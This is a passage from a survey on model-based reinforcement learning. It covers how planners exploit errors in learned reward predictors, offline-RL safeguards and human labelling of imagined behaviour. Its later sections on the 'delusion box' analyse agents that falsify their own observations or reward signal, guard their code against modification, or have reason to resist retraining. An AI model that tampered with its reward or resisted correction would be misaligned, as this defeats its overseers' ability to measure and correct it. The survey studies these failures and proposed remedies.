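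The main objections come from *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024), which analyses the loss that compares reward sequences and ignores states. Suppose a game has 20 moves, each left or right, and only the last move affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model predicts these rewards correctly, except that it predicts 100 for going right 20 times in a row. With random play, about one game in a million would expose the error, even though the data cover every real state and action well. A model that learned to predict the next state would need far less data to get this right.

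The false reward would barely affect Talvitie's planner, because it averages over random rollouts and almost none of them go right every time. A planner that searched for the best sequence would choose that one, predicting a reward of 100 and receiving 0. The hallucinated reward error is therefore a good guide for a planner whose rollouts resemble the training data, but a much weaker one for a planner that optimizes hard. An agent that keeps playing would try the sequence and record the actual reward, but Jiang's dataset is fixed.

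Jiang's other example has random transitions, and a wrong model can again have a lower loss than the true one. The first move leads with equal probability to state A, where left gives a reward of 1, or state C, where right gives a reward of 1. The other choice gives 0. A wrong model that always leads to a state where both choices give 0.5 correctly predicts the average reward of every sequence of actions chosen without seeing the state. But it also predicts 0.5 for the policy that looks at the state and picks the rewarded action, and that policy actually gets 1. Talvitie's two assumptions exclude this situation.

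### Distrusting the model instead

Talvitie's later work moves from repairing predictions to deciding when to use them. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that loses 1 point per step as it walks down a hallway to a room where it may win a prize. Two lights show whether it has won. The model can't predict the lights, so it outputs an average brightness of one third, which never occurs. No data can determine what that state is worth, and the agent's value table happens to treat a dim light as off. The agent therefore never wins in the model and never learns to walk to the room. Shortening the rollouts to a single simulated step didn't fix this. The paper proposes computing the range of outcomes possible under the model and giving less weight to predictions where that range is wide.

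In robotics, the opposite danger is that a reward predictor will count imagined failures as successes. *WMPO* (2025) trains robot policies inside a video model and uses a classifier trained on real recordings to classify the imagined ones. This is the ordinary training that did poorly in Shooter. An attempt counts as a success if any short clip passes a threshold, so one misclassified clip is enough to make a failure pass. If each of 50 clips had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of failed attempts would pass. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a similar classifier and stops each rollout once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90, so the policy can't keep collecting reward after the task is done. The same project trained no reward predictor for a second world model, because the researchers considered that model too inaccurate to optimize a policy inside.

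*HaWMPO* (2026) lowers the predicted reward where the imagined video looks unreliable:

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

H is a learned score for how hallucinated the steps are, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and H = 0.8, a reward of 1 becomes 0.2. The penalty makes sense when the model's errors produce false successes. In Shooter, where every imagined hit looks wrong, the same penalty would cut the reward for a genuine bullseye from 20 to 4.

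## Learning from fixed data and from human labels: guards against overrated plans

Penalties like the one in *HaWMPO* come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until its training is over. The recordings come from other policies, such as an older controller for the same robot. The agent can train a reward predictor on the recorded rewards as usual, but it receives no new rewards that could reveal the predictor's errors. If no recorded game contains the step left from square 4, nothing corrects the overrated reward that causes the shuttle, and more training only gives the optimizer more time to find such errors.

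### Subtracting the uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for a state and action, and λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of estimated error. The agent then trains on short rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does, but with r̃ as its reward.

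The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that u is never smaller than the distance between the model's distribution of next states and the true one, and that λ is γ times a bound on the size of the value function. A model error at one step can then change the return by at most λu. So for every policy the penalized return in the model is no higher than the true return. It is also no more than 2λε lower, where ε is the discounted sum of u that the policy meets in the model. One λε covers a model that underrates the policy, and the other is the penalty itself. Since the learned policy π̂ has the highest penalized return of all,

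true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λε(π), for every policy π

The model learned from the data of the policy that made the recordings, so that policy should have a small ε, and π̂ should do at least about as well as it. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, λ is 99. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε is 1 and the guarantee allows a loss of 198, while possible returns span only 200, from −100 to 100.

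The proof treats the reward function as known. Yu and colleagues note that it extends to a learned one if the reward counts as part of the next state, so that u also covers errors in predicted reward. In practice they train several networks, each of which outputs an average and a spread for the next state and reward, and set u to the largest spread. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. If every network predicts a small spread, there is almost no penalty even where the predictions are wrong.

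In the corridor, suppose that few recorded games reached square 5, and that u is 0.3 both for the step onto the far coin and for the overrated step left from square 4. Elsewhere it is 0. With γ = 0.9, the penalized returns from square 2 are:

| λ | Shuttle | Far coin | Near coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.71 | 0.89 | 1 |

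With a small penalty, the agent still ranks the shuttle highest, and with a large one it settles for the near coin. Any λ between about 0.5 and 2.5 gives the right choice, but that range can't be found from the recordings. Yu and colleagues leave the choice of λ to the user.

The MOPO paper tests the method on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset of partly expert recordings of a one-legged hopper, on which MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation of the recordings 111.9.

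A penalty also lets the agent leave the recorded behaviour when the gain is large enough. In one test, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run and replaced the original rewards with rewards for jumping. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new rewards, and MOPO reached 4,017.

### Ending the rollout in unfamiliar territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published in the same month, uses a stricter rule. Its agent trains four dynamics models and measures the largest disagreement between any two of them about the next state. If this disagreement exceeds a threshold, the agent treats the state and action as unknown and moves the rollout to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. In the corridor, with a reward of −2 per move in HALT, the shuttle's predicted return falls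 from 2.13 to about −14.

MOPO's agent can cross a doubtful region briefly and return, paying as it goes, while MOReL's agent can't return. Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee therefore depends on how soon the best policy needs an unknown step. Apart from terms that shrink with more data and better planning, the loss is at most

2r_max / (1 − γ) × γᵀ

where T is the first time the best policy takes an unknown step. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the bound is about 10 if that happens after 300 steps and about 181 if it happens after 10. They also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

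Their experiments included a planner without the rule. It often did as well as the best earlier methods at first, but on three of the four simulated robots its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With the rule, learning was stable, and the return in the model never rose much above the real return.

MOReL assumes a known reward function. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward function. MOReL's practical detector compares only predicted next states, so it wouldn't flag a wrong reward prediction if its four models agreed on where the token lands.

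Later work still uses both rules as components. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOPO's penalty and MOReL's early ending into one framework where they can be combined. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts much as MOReL does, but with a reward of 0 afterwards instead of a large negative one. Ending a rollout this way deters the agent only where continuing would be worth more than 0.

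### Failure with a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The score of MOBILE, then the strongest method with an uncertainty penalty, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one hopper dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one for a two-legged walker. If these methods work by guarding against model errors, they should do best with a model that has none. With a perfect model the uncertainty is 0, so these penalties vanish and MOPO's procedure becomes the same as MOBILE's.

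Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts, which start from recorded states and last one or five steps. Some states can be reached only on the last step, whatever the policy does. The value estimates of these edge-of-reach states are used to compute the training targets for earlier states, but training never updates the estimates themselves because no rollout continues from those states.

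The corridor shows how this can mislead an agent even when its model predicts every reward and move correctly. Suppose that all recorded games start on square 3 or 4 and walk right to the far coin, and that rollouts last one step. Square 2 then appears only at the end of a rollout. Its true value is 1.62, but suppose the value network initially estimates it at 4. Stepping left from square 3 then seems worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the value of square 3 rises to 3.6. Stepping left from square 4 now seems worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, which is more than the coin worth 2 on the next square, so the agent turns away from the coin.

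If each square had its own stored value, the error would go no further. In a network, raising the value of square 3 will probably also raise the value of square 2, and the next update starts from the higher number. On D4RL, Sims and colleagues saw value estimates grow beyond 10¹⁰.

Errors in predicted reward can't explain numbers of this size. In the walker task, the learned model's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the true simulator. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 4 at every step adds up to a discounted total of only about 400. For the half-cheetah and the hopper, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

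Sims and colleagues also tested the explanation directly in a small task where a point moves around a plane. When they used the true dynamics but cut rollouts from the full 30 steps to 10, the agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The agent learned the task once they supplied the correct values for just the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

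The remedy, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value networks (usually ten) and uses the lowest estimate in each target. The networks' estimates differ most for states that training never updates, so those states get low values. On the datasets below, RAVL worked with both models.

| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
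| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The older penalties may have worked because model uncertainty is usually higher far from the recorded states, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty was correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.49. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties helped by accident, but correlations this modest leave open the possibility that they also helped in other ways.

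### How much the edge-of-reach problem explains

The result is strong for D4RL, the benchmark on which these methods became popular. Sims and colleagues say that the learned models there are highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach effect dominates, but that other tasks could combine it with real model errors.

It has little bearing on cases in which the policy trained on whole games. The VizDoom controller that stopped the monsters from firing had no value function, and its simulated games ran to the player's death or the time limit, so its success in the model came from model errors. DreamerV3's collapse in a frozen model of Pong is harder to classify because its rollouts lasted only 15 steps. But the agent kept playing, so the states it reached could become starting points for later rollouts. That should have limited any overestimates of their values, so model errors are still the likelier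 cause.

The claim that all existing penalty methods fail with a perfect model also seems too broad. It holds for methods that use short rollouts. But *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a claim that MOReL does not need severely truncated rollouts, and longer rollouts leave fewer states that can be reached only on the last step.

The evidence for RAVL is weaker on images than on robot positions and speeds. On video recordings of simulated robots, RAVL averaged 37.6 and an offline version of DreamerV2 averaged 35.5, with a spread of 7 to 12 points between runs. RAVL did better on video when Sims and colleagues kept the old uncertainty penalty, which suggests that errors in the image model still mattered.

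### Longer rollouts and cloned policies

Newer methods tend to lengthen the rollouts. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty altogether. Their agent, NEUBAY, learns from returns that add up H predicted rewards before the value estimate comes in:

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ᴴ + γᴴQ

With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces an error in the value estimate Q at the end of a rollout to 95% of its size after 5 steps and to 8% after 256. A long rollout therefore depends less on the value function and more on the reward predictor and the predicted states, which training can compare with recorded data. NEUBAY often plans 64 to 512 steps ahead and stops a rollout early when the predictions of an ensemble of models differ too much. It then uses the value estimate for the remainder, whereas MOReL applies a penalty.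 Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

Ni and colleagues use a small example to show how pessimism can make an agent miss a better option. A machine has two arms, and the recordings contain only pulls of arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 with 50% probability. An agent with a large enough penalty always pulls arm 0, even if arm 1 gives that reward every time. NEUBAY treats the ensemble as a range of possible worlds and trains an agent with memory to do well on average across them. That agent tries arm 1 a few times when it starts acting and keeps whichever arm is better. However, it explores in the real task, which might be unacceptable in a hospital. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new best scores on seven, with its advantage mainly on low-quality recordings.

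Other methods reduce the number of predictions that a long rollout needs. The model in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), known as MAC, takes a block of moves and predicts the state after all of them. With blocks of ten, a rollout of 100 steps needs ten predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build on each other. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, directly predict the state any chosen number of steps ahead.

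MAC also limits what the policy can choose. It clones the policy that made the recordings, samples several blocks of moves from the clone, and takes the block with the highest estimated value. Like the policy prior in MuZero's search, the clone makes it unlikely that the candidates will include an overrated move absent from the recordings. Choosing among fewer candidates also weakens the optimizer's curse.

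*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) extended this to images. Its reward predictor outputs the discounted sum of rewards for a whole block, and, as in MuZero, the latent state doesn't have to reconstruct the picture. MAC-v2 solved 53% of tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, and 95% of tasks with a small button puzzle. The best of seven other methods solved 13% and 22%. Two older methods that use an uncertainty penalty and five-step rollouts, one of them based on DreamerV2, solved almost none. But on two simulated robot control tasks, MAC-v2 scored 31, against 53 for the best method without a model.

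### MuZero on recorded games

MuZero can learn offline with hardly any change. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) call this version MuZero Unplugged in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*. It uses Reanalyse, which takes a stored position, runs a new search from it with the latest network, and trains on the new visit shares and value estimate. The reward targets are still the recorded rewards. An online agent mixes these positions with new games, while MuZero Unplugged trains only on stored positions. It set a new best result on RL Unplugged, a benchmark that includes recorded Atari games, without a penalty for uncertainty or any other adaptation to fixed data.

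This is surprising, because the policy network learns from the search's own results and is not directly constrained by what the recorded players did. If the model predicts a false reward for a move that no one played, the search visits that move more often. The policy network then learns to give the move a higher prior, which leads the next search to visit it even more.

The data probably helped. The Atari recordings in RL Unplugged come from agents at many stages of training, so the reward predictor is trained on the rewards for a wide range of moves, both good and clumsy. Recordings from a single expert would leave far more moves unlabelled, so the good results don't show that a fixed dataset is harmless for MuZero in general.

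### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of Minecraft gameplay by paid players, recorded with their keyboard and mouse actions. The reward labels come from events the game logged, such as picking up an item. A recorded moment receives a reward when the player completes the given task, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe. The reward predictor therefore learns from what human players achieved, and few of them spent time on the odd behaviour that an optimizer might find.

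Training has three stages. First, the world model learns to predict the video from the actions. The agent then learns to imitate the players and to predict the reward labels. Finally, the policy improves by playing imagined games, much as DreamerV3's does, while the world model stays frozen.

The policy update in this last stage uses only the sign of the advantage, which limits the damage from wrong rewards. An imagined reward that is 500 too high pushes the policy no harder than one that is 0.5 too high. A small error can still do harm if it turns a negative advantage into a positive one, as it did for the shuttle.

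The other feature is a penalty for moving away from the policy that imitates the players:

Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the imitation policy. Kieto's anchor uses the same kind of divergence with the two policies swapped. Suppose the players chose one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time. Dreamer 4's penalty is then 1.61, while Kieto's is 0.64. As the players' use of the second action falls towards zero, Dreamer 4's penalty grows without limit, while Kieto's never exceeds 0.69. Dreamer 4's version therefore guards better against actions that the recordings hardly contain, where the reward predictor is untested. It does less to stop the policy from dropping actions that the players took regularly.

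Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in about 0.7% of its hour-long test games and an iron pickaxe in about 29%. Training on imagined games improved on the imitation policy it started from. Most of the skill still came from the human recordings, and the penalty keeps the agent close to them, so the result doesn't show that a policy could be optimized freely against such a model.

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, used the same method on a smaller scale. They recorded ten versions of an agent playing Atari Boxing against an opponent whose actions were partly random. They cloned the recorded behaviour, then trained the clone on predicted rewards in a frozen world model. The resulting policy improved on the original clone in all three runs.

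### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

So far the recorded rewards came from a game or a simulator. For many tasks no program can compute the reward, so people have to label behaviour as good or bad, and the reward predictor learns from their labels. These labels are expensive, and an agent that collects its own experience may do something dangerous before anyone has labelled it as dangerous.

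Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use the optimizer to find the reward predictor's mistakes. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a dynamics model trained on existing data. It searches this model for behaviour that would be informative to label, shows the imagined behaviour to a person, trains an ensemble of reward predictors on the person's labels, and repeats the search. The agent doesn't act in the real environment during this process.

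The search has four aims, and each suits a different kind of error:

- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes rewards that the predictor has invented
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which exposes invented penalties and supplies examples of unsafe states
- behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees most
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far

In the corridor, a search for the highest predicted reward would find the plan of shuttling between squares 3 and 4. The person would see a token stepping back and forth and label it worthless, and that label would lower the prediction of 0.5 before the agent had made a real move. The search is the same computation a planner does when it exploits the error, but here the result is used to correct the prediction instead of to choose a move.

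This search alone wouldn't correct the underrated coin's predicted reward on square 5, because a plan that ends there isn't rated highly enough to be shown. The search for disagreement finds the coin if the predictors differ about its reward. If they all make the same error, only the search for unfamiliar behaviour will find it.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that label behaviour with the task's true reward. The tasks included steering a point to a goal in two dimensions while avoiding a trap, and playing a car racing game from images. ReQueST's learned reward predictors transferred to new starting positions significantly better than those of methods that ask for labels on behaviour from the real environment. The method also learned to recognize unsafe states without visiting them, and corrected cases of reward hacking before the agent was deployed.

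Simulated users don't get tired or misread blurry images as people do. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with human contractors in a first-person 3D world, where the agent had to collect apples without falling off an edge. Contractors first controlled the agent safely to provide data for the dynamics model, and contractors then judged videos that the model generated. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning, which has to fall to learn that falling is bad.

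Like Talvitie's method for Shooter, ReQueST trains its reward predictor on the model's own images. A person may well recognize a hit from a broken explosion when a hand-written reward function doesn't. But Talvitie's labels came from running the real game alongside the model, so they also compensated for errors in the predicted states, whereas a person judges only the model's images. If a fireball wrongly vanishes in the model of Take Cover, the person will correctly label the player as safe on every imagined screen, and a plan that relies on vanishing fireballs will keep its high score.

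## The delusion box: formal agents that can falsify what they observe

In the Take Cover case, the images a person labelled were wrong by accident. An agent might also falsify what it sees on purpose, if doing so scored well. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would do this if they could. Their agents are idealized and have unlimited computing power, so the answers rest on argument rather than experiment.

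### A box that rewrites observations

The thought experiment splits the world into an inner environment and a device, the delusion box. Everything the inner environment sends out passes through the box before it reaches the agent:

oₜ = dₜ(oₜᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the true observation, o is the one the agent receives, and d is the program the box runs. At every step the agent chooses both an ordinary action and d. The box starts with a program that changes nothing. In the corridor, the observation would be a picture of the board together with the reward number, and the agent could replace either with anything. The loose cable on square 3 was a crude version of this, since it falsified only the reward.

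According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, would find ways to control its own reward channel.

Ring and Orseau's agents are all variants of AIXI. Each one considers every computer program that could be its environment and discards those that contradict its history h, the sequence of actions and observations so far. The total prior weight of the programs that remain is ρ(h). AIXI gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple environments start out more probable. The agent takes the action a with the highest value:

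v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it. The value of a history is its utility u, multiplied by a weight w for how far ahead it lies, plus the value of the best next action. The agents differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Utility at step t | Weight of future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | u = rₜ, the reward received, from 0 to 1 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
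| Goal-seeking | u = g(o₁, …, oₜ), which is 1 when the observations meet the goal (at most once) and otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction-seeking | u = 1 if the agent predicted oₜ correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next m steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | u = −ρ(h) | 1 for the step exactly m ahead, otherwise 0 |

### Who uses the box

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without the box. Setting the box to output a reward of 1 is worth more than P per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in any world that has no box. The reward-seeking agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

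P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9, so an agent that already does well needs more confidence in the box.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step of delay, so it prefers the sequence of observations that meets the goal soonest, and the box can provide a shorter one. If the shortest sequence that meets the goal has n observations and reaching the goal without the box takes l actions, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. From square 2 of the corridor, the far coin is three moves away. If a single picture of the token on square 5 meets the goal, the threshold is 2¹⁻³, or one quarter. If the goal needs three observations in a row, the box saves no time, so this argument doesn't show that the agent would use it.

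A prediction-seeking agent does best when its observations are easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the weight of the remaining programs, so the agent reaches a hypothesis with prior weight p after about −log₂ p mistakes. The hypothesis that a delusion box exists covers many environments, so it has more prior weight than the one true environment. If the weights were 1/8 and 1/1,024, the agent would believe in the box after about 3 mistakes but would need about 10 to learn how the world behind it works. Once the box seems more likely than not, the agent programs it to output something predictable and makes no more mistakes.

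The knowledge-seeking agent instead seeks a history that as few programs as possible could have produced. The box's output can't rule out many programs, because the agent wrote the box's program and every environment that contains a box would return the same output. In the example, fake observations could never bring ρ(h) below 1/8, while real ones can bring it down towards 1/1,024. So this agent mostly leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

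They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. That seems a stretch. The agent avoids the box, but it has no assigned task that it could fail to do. It isn't trying to collect the coins, and its formula gives an unpredictable flicker as much value as a discovery.

The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward signal and can still observe everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and so can no longer see the world.

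In a second version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its original code survives. Maximizing reward is therefore equivalent to keeping that code intact, so the agent still responds to threats even though it ignores its task.

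### Dewey's reply: utility over observations

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that the agent should not add up the rewards it expects to receive. It should apply a utility function U to each possible future:

action = argmaxₐ Σ P(h′ | ha) U(h′)

The sum runs over complete future histories h′. The agent may also hold a pool of candidate functions and weight each by its probability given the history. In the corridor, let U be 2 if the picture ever shows the token on square 5 and 1 if it shows square 1. Pulling the cable now gains nothing, because U doesn't read the reward number. (Scoring the future by a function that the agent holds now is also the idea behind current-reward-function optimization.)

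The box, however, can falsely show the token on square 5. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, objects to a similar proposal because its utility function still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has this kind of utility function, and it uses the box.

If the history includes actions as well as observations, U could give 0 to every history in which the agent reprogrammed the box, since programming it is itself an action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues more generally that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function over histories can avoid the problem by giving reward only while the agent follows that policy. But as the paper acknowledges, a designer who could write down that policy would not need the reward function.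 A useful U has to recognize forms of tampering that nobody listed, such as holding a picture in front of the camera.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions over histories and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Whether that policy uses the delusion box still depends on the utility function.

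### Hibbard's reply: utility over a world model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, moved the utility function from what the agent sees to what it infers. During a training period the agent looks for the most probable model q of its history, with shorter models favoured. Then it switches to its permanent utility:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z stands for the possible internal states of the model. The designer can't name a variable in a model that doesn't exist yet, so the utility function starts as a description, such as "the health of John Smith", which the agent matches to something in the model once the model exists.

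One of Hibbard's two examples is a guessing game. A variable s takes a random value, true or false, on every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent sees s and earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value. It also has a box that replaces what it sees with a value the agent chooses. While the box is off, the agent guesses right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average reward of 0.875 per step.

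| Utility counts a match with | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed value | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s in the world model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent scored on guessing what the box displays does better with the box on, because it can make the box display whatever it just guessed. Hibbard's agent is scored on guessing s itself, which it can't observe while the box is on.

Training leads the model to separate s from the display. When the agent switches the box on for a step or two and then off, the display returns to its earlier value. Something behind the box must have stored that value, so the shortest model that fits the data has a separate variable for it.

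In the other example, the agent has to match a variable it never sees by inferring it from two that it does see. The three variables run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, except that on each step there is a 1% chance that one of them flips. With the box off, the agent can work out the hidden variable exactly. With the box on, it has to count through the cycle without seeing the flips as they accumulate. Under the game's rules, its guess would be right only about 66% of the time after 100 steps, falling towards 50% after that.

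Hibbard generalizes from these examples that utility of this kind is highest when the agent is sure of the state of the world, and that the agent can stay sure only by continuing to observe it. He sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau, because their utilities depend only on observations, while his also depends on the agent's actions and so can reflect whether the agent has blinded itself.

He also asks whether the agent might rewrite its utility function into one that assigns high utility to using the box. He proves that it won't, provided that it changes itself only for a strict gain, that the discount is constant, and that the environment can't alter its code. The agent judges any change by its current utility function.

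In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with his own motives. He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his world model predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. Other people with world models do become addicts, so the comparison shows at most how the mechanism could work.

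### When the model learns from falsified data

Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof, and he acknowledges several limits. The description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. If the 1% flips happened to coincide with one of the agent's actions, the agent might wrongly conclude that the action caused them. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations, so its utility no longer gives it a reason to keep the box off. The 2013 note adds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

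A model learned from false observations is more damaging. In the guessing game, suppose that someone else controls the box and that it has displayed "true" on every step since training began. The shortest model of this history has one variable, which is always true. The description "the environment variable that is observed" matches that constant, so the agent guesses "true" forever. By its own utility it scores 1 on every step, but its guesses match the real s only half the time. No later observation would correct it, because the agent has never seen anything else.

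*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that Hibbard's approach works only if the agent sometimes receives true observations, because an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than its history. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid should gather diamonds but can cover parts of its view with fake ones. The view is clean at the start, and the agent can clean it again later. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model trained to predict future views, and a utility function can refer to those diamonds.

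The same paper raises two more difficulties. First, if the utility function misreads some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can score well by entering one of them. This is close to model exploitation, except that the error is in reading the beliefs rather than in prediction. Second, further training can change how the agent represents its beliefs. If one model represents "90% sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same utility function will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to resist retraining, which is a problem because Hibbard expects real agents to keep learning. The paper proposes an agent that plans as though its current model will stay in use, which removes this reason.

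### Where a learned reward predictor belongs

Like Hibbard's utility function, the reward predictors of MuZero and Dreamer compute a number from an internal state. But a designer's description determines what Hibbard's function refers to, while training adjusts the predictors to match the reward signal, which the box can falsify. In that respect, MuZero and Dreamer are closer to Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, whose belief ρ also predicts the next reward, as part of the next observation.

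If the corridor has a switch that makes the scoring device report 2 on every move, a predictor that has never seen the switch in use may well output 0 for it, and the planner walks to the far coin. With γ = 0.9, the return from walking to that coin from square 3 is 1.8. The switch gives a reward on every move for as long as the token avoids both coins, so its predicted return is ten times the predicted reward per move. Once that predicted reward exceeds 0.18, less than a tenth of the recorded 2, a planner with no limit on moves prefers the switch, and each later move records another 2, which supports the prediction.

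Faking the picture has a different effect from faking the reward, and it matters whether the predictor is still learning.

| What scores the future | Box fakes the reward only | Box fakes the picture only |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received (Ring and Orseau) | Uses the box | No gain |
| Utility over pictures (Dewey) | No gain | Uses the box |
| Variable in an inferred model (Hibbard) | No gain | Avoids the box |
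| Reward predictor, still training | Learns to use the box | Learns that the box doesn't pay |
| Reward predictor, frozen | No gain | May use the box |

Continuing to train the reward predictor protects the agent from fake pictures, provided that its latent state distinguishes them from real ones, because the recorded reward for a painted coin is 0. MuZero's loss encourages this distinction because the rewards differ. Freezing the predictor, as Dreamer 4 does during policy training, prevents false rewards from changing it, but it will still predict a high reward for a convincing picture of success. If the box fakes both the picture and the reward, the training data contain no evidence of the deception.

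The safeguards from offline learning wouldn't work for long here either. A penalty for uncertainty keeps an agent away from a switch that is missing from its recorded data, but an agent that has used the switch a thousand times can predict its effect very accurately, so little penalty remains.

### Unlimited computation and exact beliefs

AIXI can't run on any computer. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying limits. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of this family of agents, describes them as "models of rational behavior in general environments" rather than practical algorithms. *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration that runs some of them in a web browser, has to limit how far they look ahead, sample possible futures instead of searching them all, and keep the sets of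 actions and observations small.

Limiting an agent's computation protects only weakly against the delusion box, though, because the box gives reward immediately, while many tasks give it only after a long plan. In the corridor with the switch, a search one move deep would find the box, as long as the predictor had learned how much reward it gives.

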